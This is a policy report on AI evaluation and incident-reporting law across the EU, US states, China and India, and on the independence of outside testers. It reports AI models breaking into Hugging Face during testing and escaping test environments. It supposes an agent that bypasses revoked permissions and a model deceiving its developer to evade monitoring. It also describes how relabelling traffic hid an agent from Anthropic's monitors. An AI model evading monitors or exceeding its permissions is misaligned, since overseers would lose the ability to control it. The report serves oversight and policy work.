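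### NIST's tests on hidden data

Another way to get comparable results is to have one laboratory test every model. NIST announced such a program, Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation, on July 27, 2026. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, developers can volunteer their models for tests on unseen data, and NIST scores all the models the same way. Researchers can also contribute datasets and learn how leading models perform on them.

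The program starts with models that interpret both images and text, in quantum science, genomics and public-safety video. It will expand in four phases, and the first will include only a few outside models and tasks. NIST warns that early results may not predict how a model performs elsewhere, and that publishing them does not mean government approval.

Using one laboratory avoids gaps like the one between Singapore and Korea, and hidden data makes it harder for developers to train for the test. But other countries would have to trust NIST's questions and grading without seeing them. The first topics tested also have little to do with flaws like the wrong painkiller dose.

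### How other industries recognize foreign tests

Chemical regulators solved a similar problem with an OECD system that dates from 1981. A participating country must accept safety data on a chemical from a laboratory in another participating country if the laboratory used the agreed test methods and followed agreed rules of good practice. National authorities inspect the laboratories. A company can therefore test a pesticide once instead of repeating the tests, often on animals, for each market. Each government still decides for itself whether the pesticide is safe enough to sell.

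AI testing has no equivalent of the OECD system's fixed methods or inspections. Hosted AI models are also less stable than a pesticide sample, since a developer can change them overnight. The Network's joint exercises are more like proficiency testing, a part of laboratory accreditation rather than the OECD system, in which several laboratories test the same sample to see whether their results agree.

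Separating data from decisions would still be useful for AI. Canada could accept Singapore's logs as an accurate record of the chatbot's answers, then have Canadian pharmacists grade those answers by Canadian dosing rules. This would cost much less than a new test, and Canada would not have to adopt Singapore's judgment of what is harmful. It would work only if the questions suited Canadian parents and the chatbot had not changed since the test.

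### Countries outside the Network

China and India are not members of the Network, though it planned to meet at India's AI summit in February 2026. Kenya is the only African member, and Latin America has none. Anyone can use the published guidance and the free testing software, including Moonshot, which contains the prompts from the second exercise, but non-members do not take part in choosing what to test or agreeing on good practice.

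As a member, Kenya's institute analyzed the Kiswahili results in the second exercise and wrote ten new fraud tasks for the third. Members also tested models in Mandarin, Hindi and Telugu, but neither exercise included Spanish, Portuguese or Arabic.

A recognition system can admit countries beyond its founders. India, Brazil and South Africa take part in the chemical system without belonging to the OECD, provided their laboratories follow the same rules and pass the same kind of inspection.

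## What must developers report by law, and to whom?

Joint tests and voluntary exchanges such as SAFE depend on companies choosing to cooperate. But as of December 2026, the European Union, California, China and India legally require AI companies to report certain failures to a government, and New York and Illinois will do the same from January 1, 2027.

Most of these duties begin only after someone has been hurt or an attack has occurred. None of them clearly required anyone to tell a government, before any child was harmed, that a chatbot was giving parents the adult dose of a painkiller for their children.

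### The duties compared

| Law and start date | Who reports | Trigger | To whom | How fast | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 (August 2, 2025) | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | A serious incident, such as a death | The EU's AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice | Nothing automatically |
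| EU AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk rules start December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028) | Providers of high-risk AI systems | A serious incident | The authority in the country where it happened | 2, 10 or 15 days | Nothing automatically |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, Article 14 (September 11, 2026) | Manufacturers of software and connected devices | A vulnerability that attackers are exploiting, or a severe security incident | A national response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | 24 hours, then 72 hours, then a final report | Manufacturers must inform affected users |
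| California, SB 53 (January 1, 2026) | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | A critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Anonymized yearly summary from 2027 |
| New York, RAISE Act (January 1, 2027) | Much the same developers | The same kind of incident | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Anonymized yearly summary from 2028 |
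| Illinois, SB 315 (January 1, 2027) | The same developers | The same kind of incident | State emergency agency and Attorney General | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Anonymized yearly summary by 2029 |
| China, vulnerability rules (September 1, 2021) | Makers of network products | Any vulnerability they learn of | Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | 2 days | Usually nothing until a fix exists |
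| China, incident rules (November 1, 2025) | Network operators | A cybersecurity incident above a set severity | Usually the provincial cyberspace office | 1 to 4 hours | Nothing automatically |
| India, CERT-In directions (June 2022) | Companies, service providers and public bodies | A cyber incident, including an attack on an AI system | CERT-In, the national response team | 6 hours | Nothing automatically |

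### Three sets of European rules

Article 55 of the AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The European Commission can also designate other models. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which sets out the Act as amended this year, shows that the rules apply to developers outside the EU if they offer their models there.

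A serious incident is one in which an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

A single death is therefore enough. Article 55 gives no number of days, but the Code of Practice does. The Commission published this voluntary guide in July 2025 to show developers how to comply. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the Code's deadlines depend on severity. A first report is due within 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The developer then sends updates at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Meta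 declined to sign the Code in 2025. A developer that hasn't signed still has to report, but can argue about what "undue delay" means.

Article 73 applies to products rather than models. It covers AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk because of their use, for example in hiring, education or access to essential services. If a company builds a hiring tool on Alder, that company must report serious incidents, not Alder's developer. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance* (2025) explains that reports go to national market surveillance authorities, which check whether products are safe and lawful. The deadlines, which the training company AI CERTs also lists, are two days for incidents involving critical infrastructure or widespread infringements, ten for a death and 15 for other serious incidents.

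Article 73 also bars a provider from investigating an incident by altering the system in a way that could hide the cause, unless it tells the authority first. A developer that wants to fix a hosted chatbot immediately should therefore save a copy of the faulty version first.

The Commission originally expected Article 73 to apply from August 2026. The EU then amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that the high-risk rules will now apply from December 2, 2027, for stand-alone systems and from August 2, 2028, for AI built into regulated products. Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, so it can have little practical effect before those dates. The postponement did not affect Article 55.

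The Cyber Resilience Act governs the security of products with digital elements, which include most commercial software. It covers a chatbot app installed on a phone, along with the remote computing the app needs, but generally not a chatbot used only through a website. An open-weight model could count as a product if a company supplies it commercially.

Since September 11, manufacturers have had to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in their product. They must also send a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days after a fix becomes available. For severe security incidents, the first two deadlines are the same, but the final report is due a month after the second notice.

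Whether the developer of Alder must report the hidden-text attack depends on the word "exploiting". While only the security researcher has used the attack, on their own accounts, the developer has nothing to report. Once the developer has reliable evidence that criminals are using the attack to steal files from the app's users, it has 24 hours to report it. The thefts would probably also be a personal data breach, which the developer must normally report to a data protection authority within 72 hours.

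### Which incidents count in the American states?

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) regulates "frontier" models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Their developers must report four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains access to the model's trained parameters, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
- a "catastrophic risk" comes true and causes harm;
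- the developer loses control of the model, and this causes death or injury;
- the model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading human control.

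These definitions leave out ordinary bad advice, however many people it harms. If a chatbot recommended the wrong dose of a medicine and 60 children died in 60 homes, no single incident would reach the threshold. Even if a court treated the deaths as one incident, they would fall outside the definitions because the chatbot would not have built a weapon, committed one of the listed crimes or escaped anyone's control. The legislature chose this narrow focus deliberately. Its findings mention the need to alert the public to serious risks from the most advanced models while sparing smaller companies. That purpose is reasonable for one law, but California has no general law that requires AI developers to report more common harms.

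It is also hard to tell whom the law covers, since developers rarely publish how much computing they used. In January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* (2026) listed only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers. The state can seek up to $1 million per violation, but only from developers with annual revenues above $500 million. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report but face no penalty under the law if they fail to do so.

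New York and Illinois adopted almost the same definitions with shorter deadlines. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, starting when they determine that it occurred or have enough facts to reasonably believe it did. A developer therefore can't postpone the deadline by prolonging its investigation. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has a similar rule and requires developers to report to both the state's emergency agency and its Attorney General. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, and most of it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

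All three states exempt incident reports from their public records laws. The public will get only anonymized totals, without details that could reveal trade secrets or endanger security. California's first summary is due on January 1, 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. Because the laws cover so few developers, a summary may have to be very vague to keep them anonymous.

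### Would Congress replace the state laws?

Attempts to override state AI laws have failed so far. In December 2025, Republicans dropped a plan to block them through the annual defense bill (Belanger, 2025, *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*). President Trump then issued an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal them.

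Newer bills would override some state laws and impose federal duties. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would suspend state laws on model development for three years and require large developers to report critical safety incidents to a federal center for AI standards, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

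In July, Obernolte followed it with a separate bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require reports to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. It keeps California's four kinds of incident but drops the condition of death or injury from two of them:

| Event | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Thieves copy a model's parameters, and nobody is hurt | No report | Report within 72 hours |
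| A developer loses control of a model, and nobody is hurt | No report | Report within 72 hours |
| A model deceives its developer and shows a higher catastrophic risk | Report within 15 days | Report within 72 hours |
| A chatbot's wrong dose kills a child | No report | No report |

The bill would also raise the penalties for failing to report. Each day of a continuing violation would count as a separate violation, with a penalty of up to $1 million, and smaller frontier developers could have to pay it too.

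In exchange, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says, the bill would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, audits or incident reporting. It names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. It is less clear whether states could still require reports of ordinary harms, such as deaths from bad medical advice. They could if "incident reporting" covers only catastrophic risks. If it covers all incidents, they could not, even though the bill does not require those reports either.

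All three state laws let officials accept compliance with a federal rule that is at least as strict, so developers could avoid filing the same report several times even if the state laws aren't overridden. New York still requires a copy of each report, and Illinois also requires the federal rule to include independent audits.

*Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*, from the Office of Rep. Nathaniel Moran, describes another bill, under which developers of the most advanced models would report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents. This bill comes closer to covering flaws, because a dangerous capability can exist before anyone misuses it. None of these bills is law. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by September 17.

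#### Thallam's case for a reporting regime

*With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time* (Thallam, 2026), published by Lawfare on November 13, makes a case for federal reporting that does not depend on how dangerous the models are. It argues that the recent testing failures at OpenAI and Anthropic happened because the test environments were faulty, not because models outsmarted the people overseeing them, and that years-old cybersecurity standards could have prevented them. Congress could plausibly respond by setting up an incident-reporting regime.

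If that diagnosis is right, the wording of the reporting trigger matters a great deal. SB 53 probably did not require a report when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, because nobody is known to have been injured. The FRONTIER Act's "loss of control" trigger would probably cover a model that escaped from its test environment. But if staff had mistakenly left a connection open, as in the Anthropic and Meta cases, the developer could argue that the model did only what its environment allowed.

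A trigger based on the event would avoid this argument. The SAFE draft has one for any unauthorized access to someone else's system. The EU's Code of Practice, which sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, also appears to cover such break-ins. Congress could copy either approach without deciding what it means for a model to be under control.

### China and India

China's vulnerability rules are the only ones in the table that require reports of faults nobody has yet exploited. A company that makes a network product, which can include AI software, must report a vulnerability to the industry ministry within two days of learning about it. Researchers generally may not publish the details before a fix exists. They also may not share an unpublished vulnerability with foreign organizations or individuals other than the product's maker.

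If the security researcher lived in Shanghai, they could warn the developers of Alder and Birch about the hidden text, but apparently could not ask CERT/CC to coordinate between them. The Chinese government would also learn about unpatched flaws in Chinese products almost immediately, and could use them for spying. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act carries a similar but smaller risk, because it covers only vulnerabilities that attackers are already exploiting.

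China's cybersecurity incident rules, in force since November 2025, apply to AI companies as network operators. Companies must report incidents above a set severity, such as a leak of more than a million people's data, within one hour for critical infrastructure and usually within four hours otherwise. Separate rules from 2023 cover generative AI services offered to the public in mainland China. A provider that discovers illegal content in its service must stop it, correct the model and report the matter to the authorities.

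In India, CERT-In's list of reportable incidents expressly includes attacks and suspicious activity that affect AI systems. Companies must report an incident within six hours of noticing it or hearing about it. If criminals used the hidden text against Indian users, the company would have to report it. It would not have to report the wrong dose under this rule, because no attack was involved. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to manage risks and submit the results to the government, but it sets no fixed deadline for reporting an incident.

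### A death in Italy and an injury in California

Suppose Alder's developer is a large American company that has signed the EU's Code of Practice. It trained Alder with more than 10²⁶ operations and offers it in Europe and throughout the United States. At 9 a.m. on Monday, March 1, 2027, the company learns that a child in Milan has died after the parents followed Alder's advice on a painkiller. A child in Fresno, California, is in the hospital for the same reason.

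Suppose instead that Alder runs as an agent that orders medicines for hospitals. Staff revoke its permission, but it bypasses the restriction and keeps changing orders. One patient in Milan dies and another in Fresno is injured. This is probably a loss of control, although SB 53 does not define the phrase.

| Recipient | Wrong advice | Runaway agent |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Thursday, March 11 (10 days) | Thursday, March 11 (10 days) |
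| Italian authorities | A copy, where appropriate | A copy, where appropriate |
| California Office of Emergency Services | Nothing due | Tuesday, March 16 (15 days) |
| New York's AI office | Nothing due | 9 a.m. on Thursday, March 4 (72 hours) |
| Illinois emergency agency and Attorney General | Nothing due | 9 a.m. on Thursday, March 4 (72 hours) |
| Police or a public safety agency | Nothing due | 9 a.m. on Tuesday, March 2, if the agent still endangers lives (24 hours) |

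The deadlines assume that the company suspects Alder's involvement from the start. Italy's National Cybersecurity Agency, which supervises the AI market under a 2025 law, is the most likely Italian recipient. If the case is still open, the AI Office should get its first update by April 8.

In the first case, the only firm deadline comes from Europe. The company would tell California nothing about the child in Fresno. The 24-hour rule would not apply even if Alder were still giving other parents the adult dose, because it covers only critical safety incidents, and this is not one. It is unclear whether the company must tell the AI Office about Fresno, but doing so would be sensible because a second case makes it harder to dismiss the first as a coincidence.

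In the second case, the developer would have to report to three states, two of which have no victims. The state laws require reports of incidents involving a developer's models and do not say where the harm must occur, so California's definition would also cover the death in Milan. New York and Illinois would receive their reports 12 days before California's deadline, but their officials may pass reports on to other governments.

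Article 73 would add no reporting duty in March 2027 because the high-risk rules will not have started, but older laws might. If the company had sold Alder as a medical device, it would have to report the death to Italy's health ministry within 10 days and the Californian injury to the US Food and Drug Administration, normally within 30 days. A general chatbot does not become a medical device just because parents ask it medical questions, so companies can often avoid these rules by not marketing a product for medical use.

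### The OECD's common reporting framework

A company that reports the same incident in several places has to describe it several times. In February 2025, the OECD published a common framework that governments could use for their own forms. Its 29 fields fall under headings that include:

- basic facts about the incident, such as a title, description and date;
- the harm, including its type and severity;
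- the people affected;
- the economic setting, such as the industry and how widely the system was in use;
- the system, including its data, its model and the task it was performing.

These fields would record that the harm in the Milan death was physical, that the victim was a child, and that the system was a widely used chatbot giving health advice. Another country could then search for similar cases, even if its officials had described them in another language.

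A few governments use the framework internally, but none of the laws in the table requires developers to use it. The closest official link is the draft template for Article 73. *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template* says that the EU's approach "seeks alignment" with the framework. The forms in California, New York and Illinois require much less: only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model.

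A complete OECD record contains all the information a company needs to fill in the three state forms, plus details that those forms leave out. The state forms also don't require the model's name or the severity of the harm. California could make its reports easier to compare with Europe's by requiring both on its form, without changing any deadline.

### Can an outsider use these laws to report a flaw?

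The pharmacist knows in February, weeks before the death in Milan, that Alder gives the wrong dose. The American and European AI laws do not require the developer to report anything at that point. The pharmacist's options depend on the country.

California, New York and Illinois must let members of the public report critical safety incidents. But the pharmacist's finding is a flaw, not an incident, and would not meet the definition even after a child had died. Officials must review developers' reports but "may review" those from the public. Frontier developers must publish a way for people to contact them, but the laws do not require them to reply. Under SB 53, however, if an employee who works on these risks reports a serious danger through a large developer's internal channel, the company must send that person monthly updates on its investigation.

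In the EU, Article 85 of the AI Act lets anyone complain to a market surveillance authority about a suspected breach of the Act. The authority must take the complaint into account. But the pharmacist would have to argue that the developer broke a rule, which a wrong answer does not prove. A company that has built a product on Alder can complain to the AI Office about Alder's developer. Signatories of the Code of Practice also agree to make it easier for users and other outsiders to report serious incidents, but that commitment leaves out flaws that have not yet hurt anyone.

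EU whistleblower law might help some testers. It protects people, including contractors, who report breaches they learned about through their work. The recipient must acknowledge a report within seven days and normally give feedback within three months. The law could cover a tester the developer hired, but probably not the pharmacist, who has no working relationship with the company.

Security researchers will have a stronger position from December 11, 2027, when the Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to have a coordinated disclosure policy, provide an address for vulnerability reports and fix vulnerabilities without delay. Anyone will also be able to report a vulnerability to a national response team, which must inform the manufacturer if attackers are already exploiting the vulnerability. The researcher with the hidden text could use these rules if Alder is a product under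 the Act. The rules do not explicitly require the manufacturer to answer the researcher and do not cover the wrong dose.

China's 2023 rules on generative AI are the clearest example of a duty to answer complaints. Providers must give the public an easy way to complain, publish how long a response will take, deal with complaints promptly and tell people the result. A pharmacist in China could report the wrong dose through this channel without showing that anyone had hacked the system or that a child had fallen ill. However, the same channel also supports political censorship, and a provider can comply by replying without changing anything.

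A democratic country could adopt the duty to respond without the censorship. The main difficulty would be the volume of AI-generated reports. Lawmakers could limit the duty to reports with reproducible evidence, such as the pharmacist's 24 failures in 200 questions, or to reports that a coordinator has already checked. The developer would have to acknowledge such a report within a few days and later state whether it accepts the finding and what it plans to do. It could still decide not to change the model, but if a child later died, it could not claim that nobody had warned it.

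## How can third-party testers be given access and stay independent?

The pharmacist can test a chatbot through an ordinary account and needs little from its developer beyond a safe harbor. Testing the model without its filters, or testing whether the company can control its own AI agents, requires the developer's help. The developer then chooses the tester, the dates, the documents and often the fee. Testers know that the developer also decides whom to invite back, so it can influence their findings without asking for anything.

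### How invitations shape findings

Suppose a developer invites twenty testing firms. Ten are strict and report a serious concern in 60% of their tests, while the other ten are lenient and report one in 20%. If the developer invites back only the firms that reported no concern, about eight remain after two rounds, and more than six of those are lenient. The share of tests that raise a concern falls from 40% to 28%, even though the models are no safer and no tester has altered a finding.

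Testers may also censor themselves. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) draws on earlier work arguing that researchers who depend on a company's infrastructure feel pressure to avoid findings that could end their access, even if nobody censors them.

A developer can also limit what testers are able to find. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) cites reports that some developers withheld details of their models or gave testers very little time. A tester who finds nothing in three days might have found a flaw in three weeks, but the developer can still truthfully announce that outsiders tested the model.

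Organizations other than developers also have this kind of power. Adan and colleagues studied 12 African evaluation projects and asked who designed each test and who controlled the computers, data, money and model access behind it. In one project, the African research community Masakhane designed a test in six African languages but ran it on OpenAI's models with free OpenAI credits, and several co-authors worked for the company. Only two projects reached a high level of independence, and both controlled the design as well as the resources. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that this result follows partly from how they defined independence.

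The same division appears in governments' joint tests. Singapore's institute ran the fraud tasks that Kenya's had written. Like Kenya's, Canada's institute has no documented model runs in any exercise, so national wealth does not fully explain who gets to run the tests.

### What each kind of access can show

| Access | What a tester can establish | What may stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | How the product answers its users | Which component failed, and why |
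| Pre-release or unfiltered versions | What the model could do if someone got past its safeguards | How the finished product will behave |
| Trained parameters ("weights") and other internals | What happens inside the model, and whether further training brings back a behavior | How the company uses the model |
| Internal documents | What the developer knew, and whether its own tests support its claims | Practices that nobody wrote down |
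| Staff | How people make decisions, and where they see gaps | Whatever staff prefer not to mention |
| Live internal systems | Whether monitoring and containment work in practice | Anything outside the agreed scope |

The level of access testers need depends on the question. The public interface was enough to show that the chatbot answered 12% of the pharmacist's questions badly. Internal documents could show whether the developer already knew, and staff could explain why they had not fixed the problem.

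Other flaws can't be seen from outside the company. In March 2026, an employee of the evaluator METR spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to get past the systems that monitor the company's internal AI agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the flaws METR found, which a tester could not have discovered by chatting with Claude. The monitors covered only traffic labeled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Changing a single setting gave an agent's traffic a different label, and the monitors then missed it.

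Even testers who work in a developer's offices may lack what they need. In July and August, the research groups METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had broken into Hugging Face. They could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data, and the incident was so large that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) applies to such visits.

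Developers have legitimate reasons to limit access. Testers may learn trade secrets by accident, and a court may be able to demand documents that a company has shared with them. Tests on live systems can also set off false alarms. Charnock and colleagues suggest supervision, separate workspaces, limits on what testers take away, and a waiting period before they can work for a competitor. They also warn that employees may censor themselves or move sensitive conversations elsewhere when a tester is present, which a contract cannot easily prevent.

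### AEF-1, requirement by requirement

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organizations that includes METR, has published a standard called AEF-1. It sets minimum conditions for calling an outside test independent, and the tester completes a checklist for each evaluation. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks and helped develop the standard, explains how it applies AEF-1 under five headings:

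- Access and resources. The tester must at least be able to put open-ended questions to the model, and ideally to examine its internals. They also need enough computing power for repeated, exploratory tests, and enough time. SecureBio asks for versions close to the public release and for versions without safety filters. If its access was insufficient, it says so in its report.
- Conflicts of interest. The developer may not exercise organizational or financial control over the tester. The tester must disclose potential conflicts, such as staff who also work for the developer or a direct competitor. SecureBio sometimes charges developers for the cost of a test, but never accepts money that depends on the result.
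- Analytic autonomy. The tester chooses the methods, interprets the evidence and writes the report. The developer may read it in advance and point out confidential information.
- Transparent methods and results. The report says which tests the tester ran, on which version of the model, with what tools and settings, and how long they had access.
- Sensitive information. The tester may withhold dangerous details and protected intellectual property. The developer may not remove a finding because it is unfavorable, and the report must say whether redactions materially affect the conclusions.

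AEF-1 is voluntary, and testers complete their own checklists. It applies to one test at a time, so a tester could meet every condition this year and have no access next year. Adan and colleagues found that none of the eight African projects they could compare with AEF-1 documented all of its conditions, though they add that few academic evaluations anywhere would do so.

A report can comply with the rule on redactions and still be hard to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, say that Anthropic had made redactions, and list the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers know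 how much is missing, but they must trust METR's judgment of evidence they cannot see.

### The September letter on embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator has much the same access to a developer's systems, staff and documents as an employee, and usually works in the developer's offices. Bank, nuclear and meat inspectors already work this way. After METR's visits, Dario Amodei said Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar commitment. According to Charnock and colleagues, Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft signaled general support.

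The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) responded on September 18. This open letter cites posts by those four leaders and by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Its more than 100 signatories, who include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, want all frontier AI companies to embed evaluators on at least five conditions:

1. Independence. Evaluators keep full editorial control, and disclose and mitigate conflicts of interest. Frontier AI companies do not own or govern them, do no other significant business with them, and do not make payment depend on the findings.
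2. Different viewpoints. Each company embeds several organizations with different expertise and lets them publish their disagreements.
3. Transparency. Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and can speak to the company's board directly. The company may redact only for reasons such as privacy, security and trade secrets, and only within a time limit.
4. Protection from retaliation. Evaluators have reasonable protection against lawsuits, and funding they can count on even after an unflattering report.
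5. Access. Evaluators see the same relevant systems, data and workplaces as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, and can talk to staff one to one. Customers' data may be off limits.

The letter goes further than AEF-1 in several places. Its first condition, the ban on other significant business, could exclude some obvious candidates. Kalkar and colleagues report that Anthropic has partnered with the consulting firm Accenture to create an evaluation practice. A consultancy that also earned large fees from installing a developer's models would fail that condition, even if its testers were competent.

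The letter is not binding, and it leaves some practical questions open. Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators maintain a continuous presence, publish a detailed report at least every quarter, and take serious unresolved concerns to the developer's board, and eventually to a government body if the developer's governance fails. A continuous presence would also give the developer less power over whether evaluators are invited back, provided it cannot end the arrangement at will.

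### Bak-Coleman's criticisms

The Forum's own independence is also disputed. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces how money and staff move among the Forum's members, AI companies and charities. Wealthy investors in AI companies also fund charities, many of which are linked to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that supports much AI safety work. The charities fund evaluators, and staff move among the evaluators, charities and AI companies. For example, the chief executive of Guidelight, one of the organizations Bak-Coleman examines, previously advised OpenAI and ran a charity's AI program.

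Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if investors in oil companies paid for the companies' inspectors. METR's own policy has a similar test, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew the full details of a conflict would have "materially less trust in the assessment". The links do not show that anyone changed a finding, and Bak-Coleman says the concern is with the structure and how it looks from outside, rather than with individuals' motives.

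People involved in the project responded by pointing Bak-Coleman to AEF-1. That led to a second post on December 3, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), which argues that the standard has large loopholes. The Forum does not appear to have published a formal reply by December 5, but the wording of AEF-1 answers some of the post's points.

#### Recent employment

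One question on the checklist is whether staff "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors". This covers only current jobs, so someone who left OpenAI last month, or who has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. By comparison, the journal PNAS asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

AEF-1 also has a general rule that evaluators must disclose potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation, and a pending job offer clearly is one. In METR's assessment of Anthropic, one evaluator was discussing a job with the company, yet the checklist answer was "No". METR's own report disclosed the job talks in a section that Bak-Coleman cites, so readers could learn of the conflict, but disclosure did not remove it. Asking about a fixed look-back period and requiring people in job talks to step aside would fix most of this problem.

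#### Control by a competitor

AEF-1 includes the condition that "the system provider did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator". It sets no such condition for the provider's rivals, so a company could in principle control the firm that evaluates its competitor. The evaluator would have to disclose a competitor's equity stake, but the stake would not disqualify it.

Bak-Coleman's example is Goodfire, which OpenAI named as an embedded assessor in November 2026. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025. There is no public evidence that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, and it is not publicly known whether Anthropic still holds the shares. The September letter is stricter than AEF-1 here, because it says frontier AI companies in general should not own or govern evaluators. The letter might still allow a minority investment.

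#### Donors' stakes

According to Bak-Coleman, AEF-1 allows an evaluator's donors to hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. The rule on control does not cover a charity whose founder owns shares in OpenAI, because the charity and OpenAI are separate organizations. The general rule on potential conflicts could cover such a donor, but only if the evaluator knows about the holdings and considers them relevant. The September letter does not mention donors either. The simplest remedy would be for evaluators to ask their major donors about such holdings and publish the answers.

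#### Future access

Bak-Coleman also argues that AEF-1 cannot stop the prospect of future access from influencing a current evaluation. This is the hardest criticism to answer, because a standard for one test does little to control whom the developer invites to the next. The letter's fourth condition helps by protecting evaluators' funding and shielding them from lawsuits, but it does not guarantee them another invitation. A long contract that the developer cannot easily cancel or a legal right of access would help more.

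### What European law requires

Besides reporting serious incidents, developers covered by Article 55 of the AI Act must assess and mitigate systemic risk. The Act does not itself require outside testers, but Appendix 3.5 of the voluntary Code of Practice commits signatories to "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations". The Code allows exceptions, such as when a signatory searches for qualified evaluators and finds none.

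The Code does not fully settle who is qualified and independent. On October 21, 2026, the AI Office published a report on a workshop where it presented a scoring system for evaluators to experts from 19 organizations. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* says that evaluators need expertise in the risk they assess and must be free from the developer's "managerial, financial or operational influence". The report gives the AI Office's current views, which may change, and creates no new legal duty. It will probably still matter because the AI Office judges whether developers comply with the Act.

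"Financial influence" will need a careful definition. If any payment counts, a developer could not hire a tester, and someone else would have to pay. If only ownership counts, a testing firm could earn most of its income from one developer and still qualify as independent.

The Commission can also evaluate models itself. The Act lets it request access through a programming interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Draft rules specify that this includes model weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and every level of access the developer gives its own employees, according to an April comment by the Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group that supports the change. An evaluator with this power would not need the developer's goodwill to run another test, but it would not be independent of the Commission.

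### The White House agreement and US laws

In autumn 2026, the White House reached an agreement with AI companies that involves independent assessments. *Schellman CEO*, an opinion article in Fortune (Desai, 2026), argues that the agreement has a giant loophole and asks who audits the auditors. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments and would benefit if assessors had to be accredited. The question is still a good one, because a company that can choose any assessor could pick someone lenient.

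Because an agreement with the White House is not a statute, a company that breaks it risks political trouble but no fine, unless the terms also appear in an enforceable contract or a regulation.

Several laws and bills would create "independent verification organizations", which are licensed or officially recognized bodies that check AI systems against set criteria. Kalkar and colleagues list the main measures:

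| Measure | Status | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law | Requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028 |
| California SB 813 | Passed in September 2026 | Lets a state agency recognize verification organizations |
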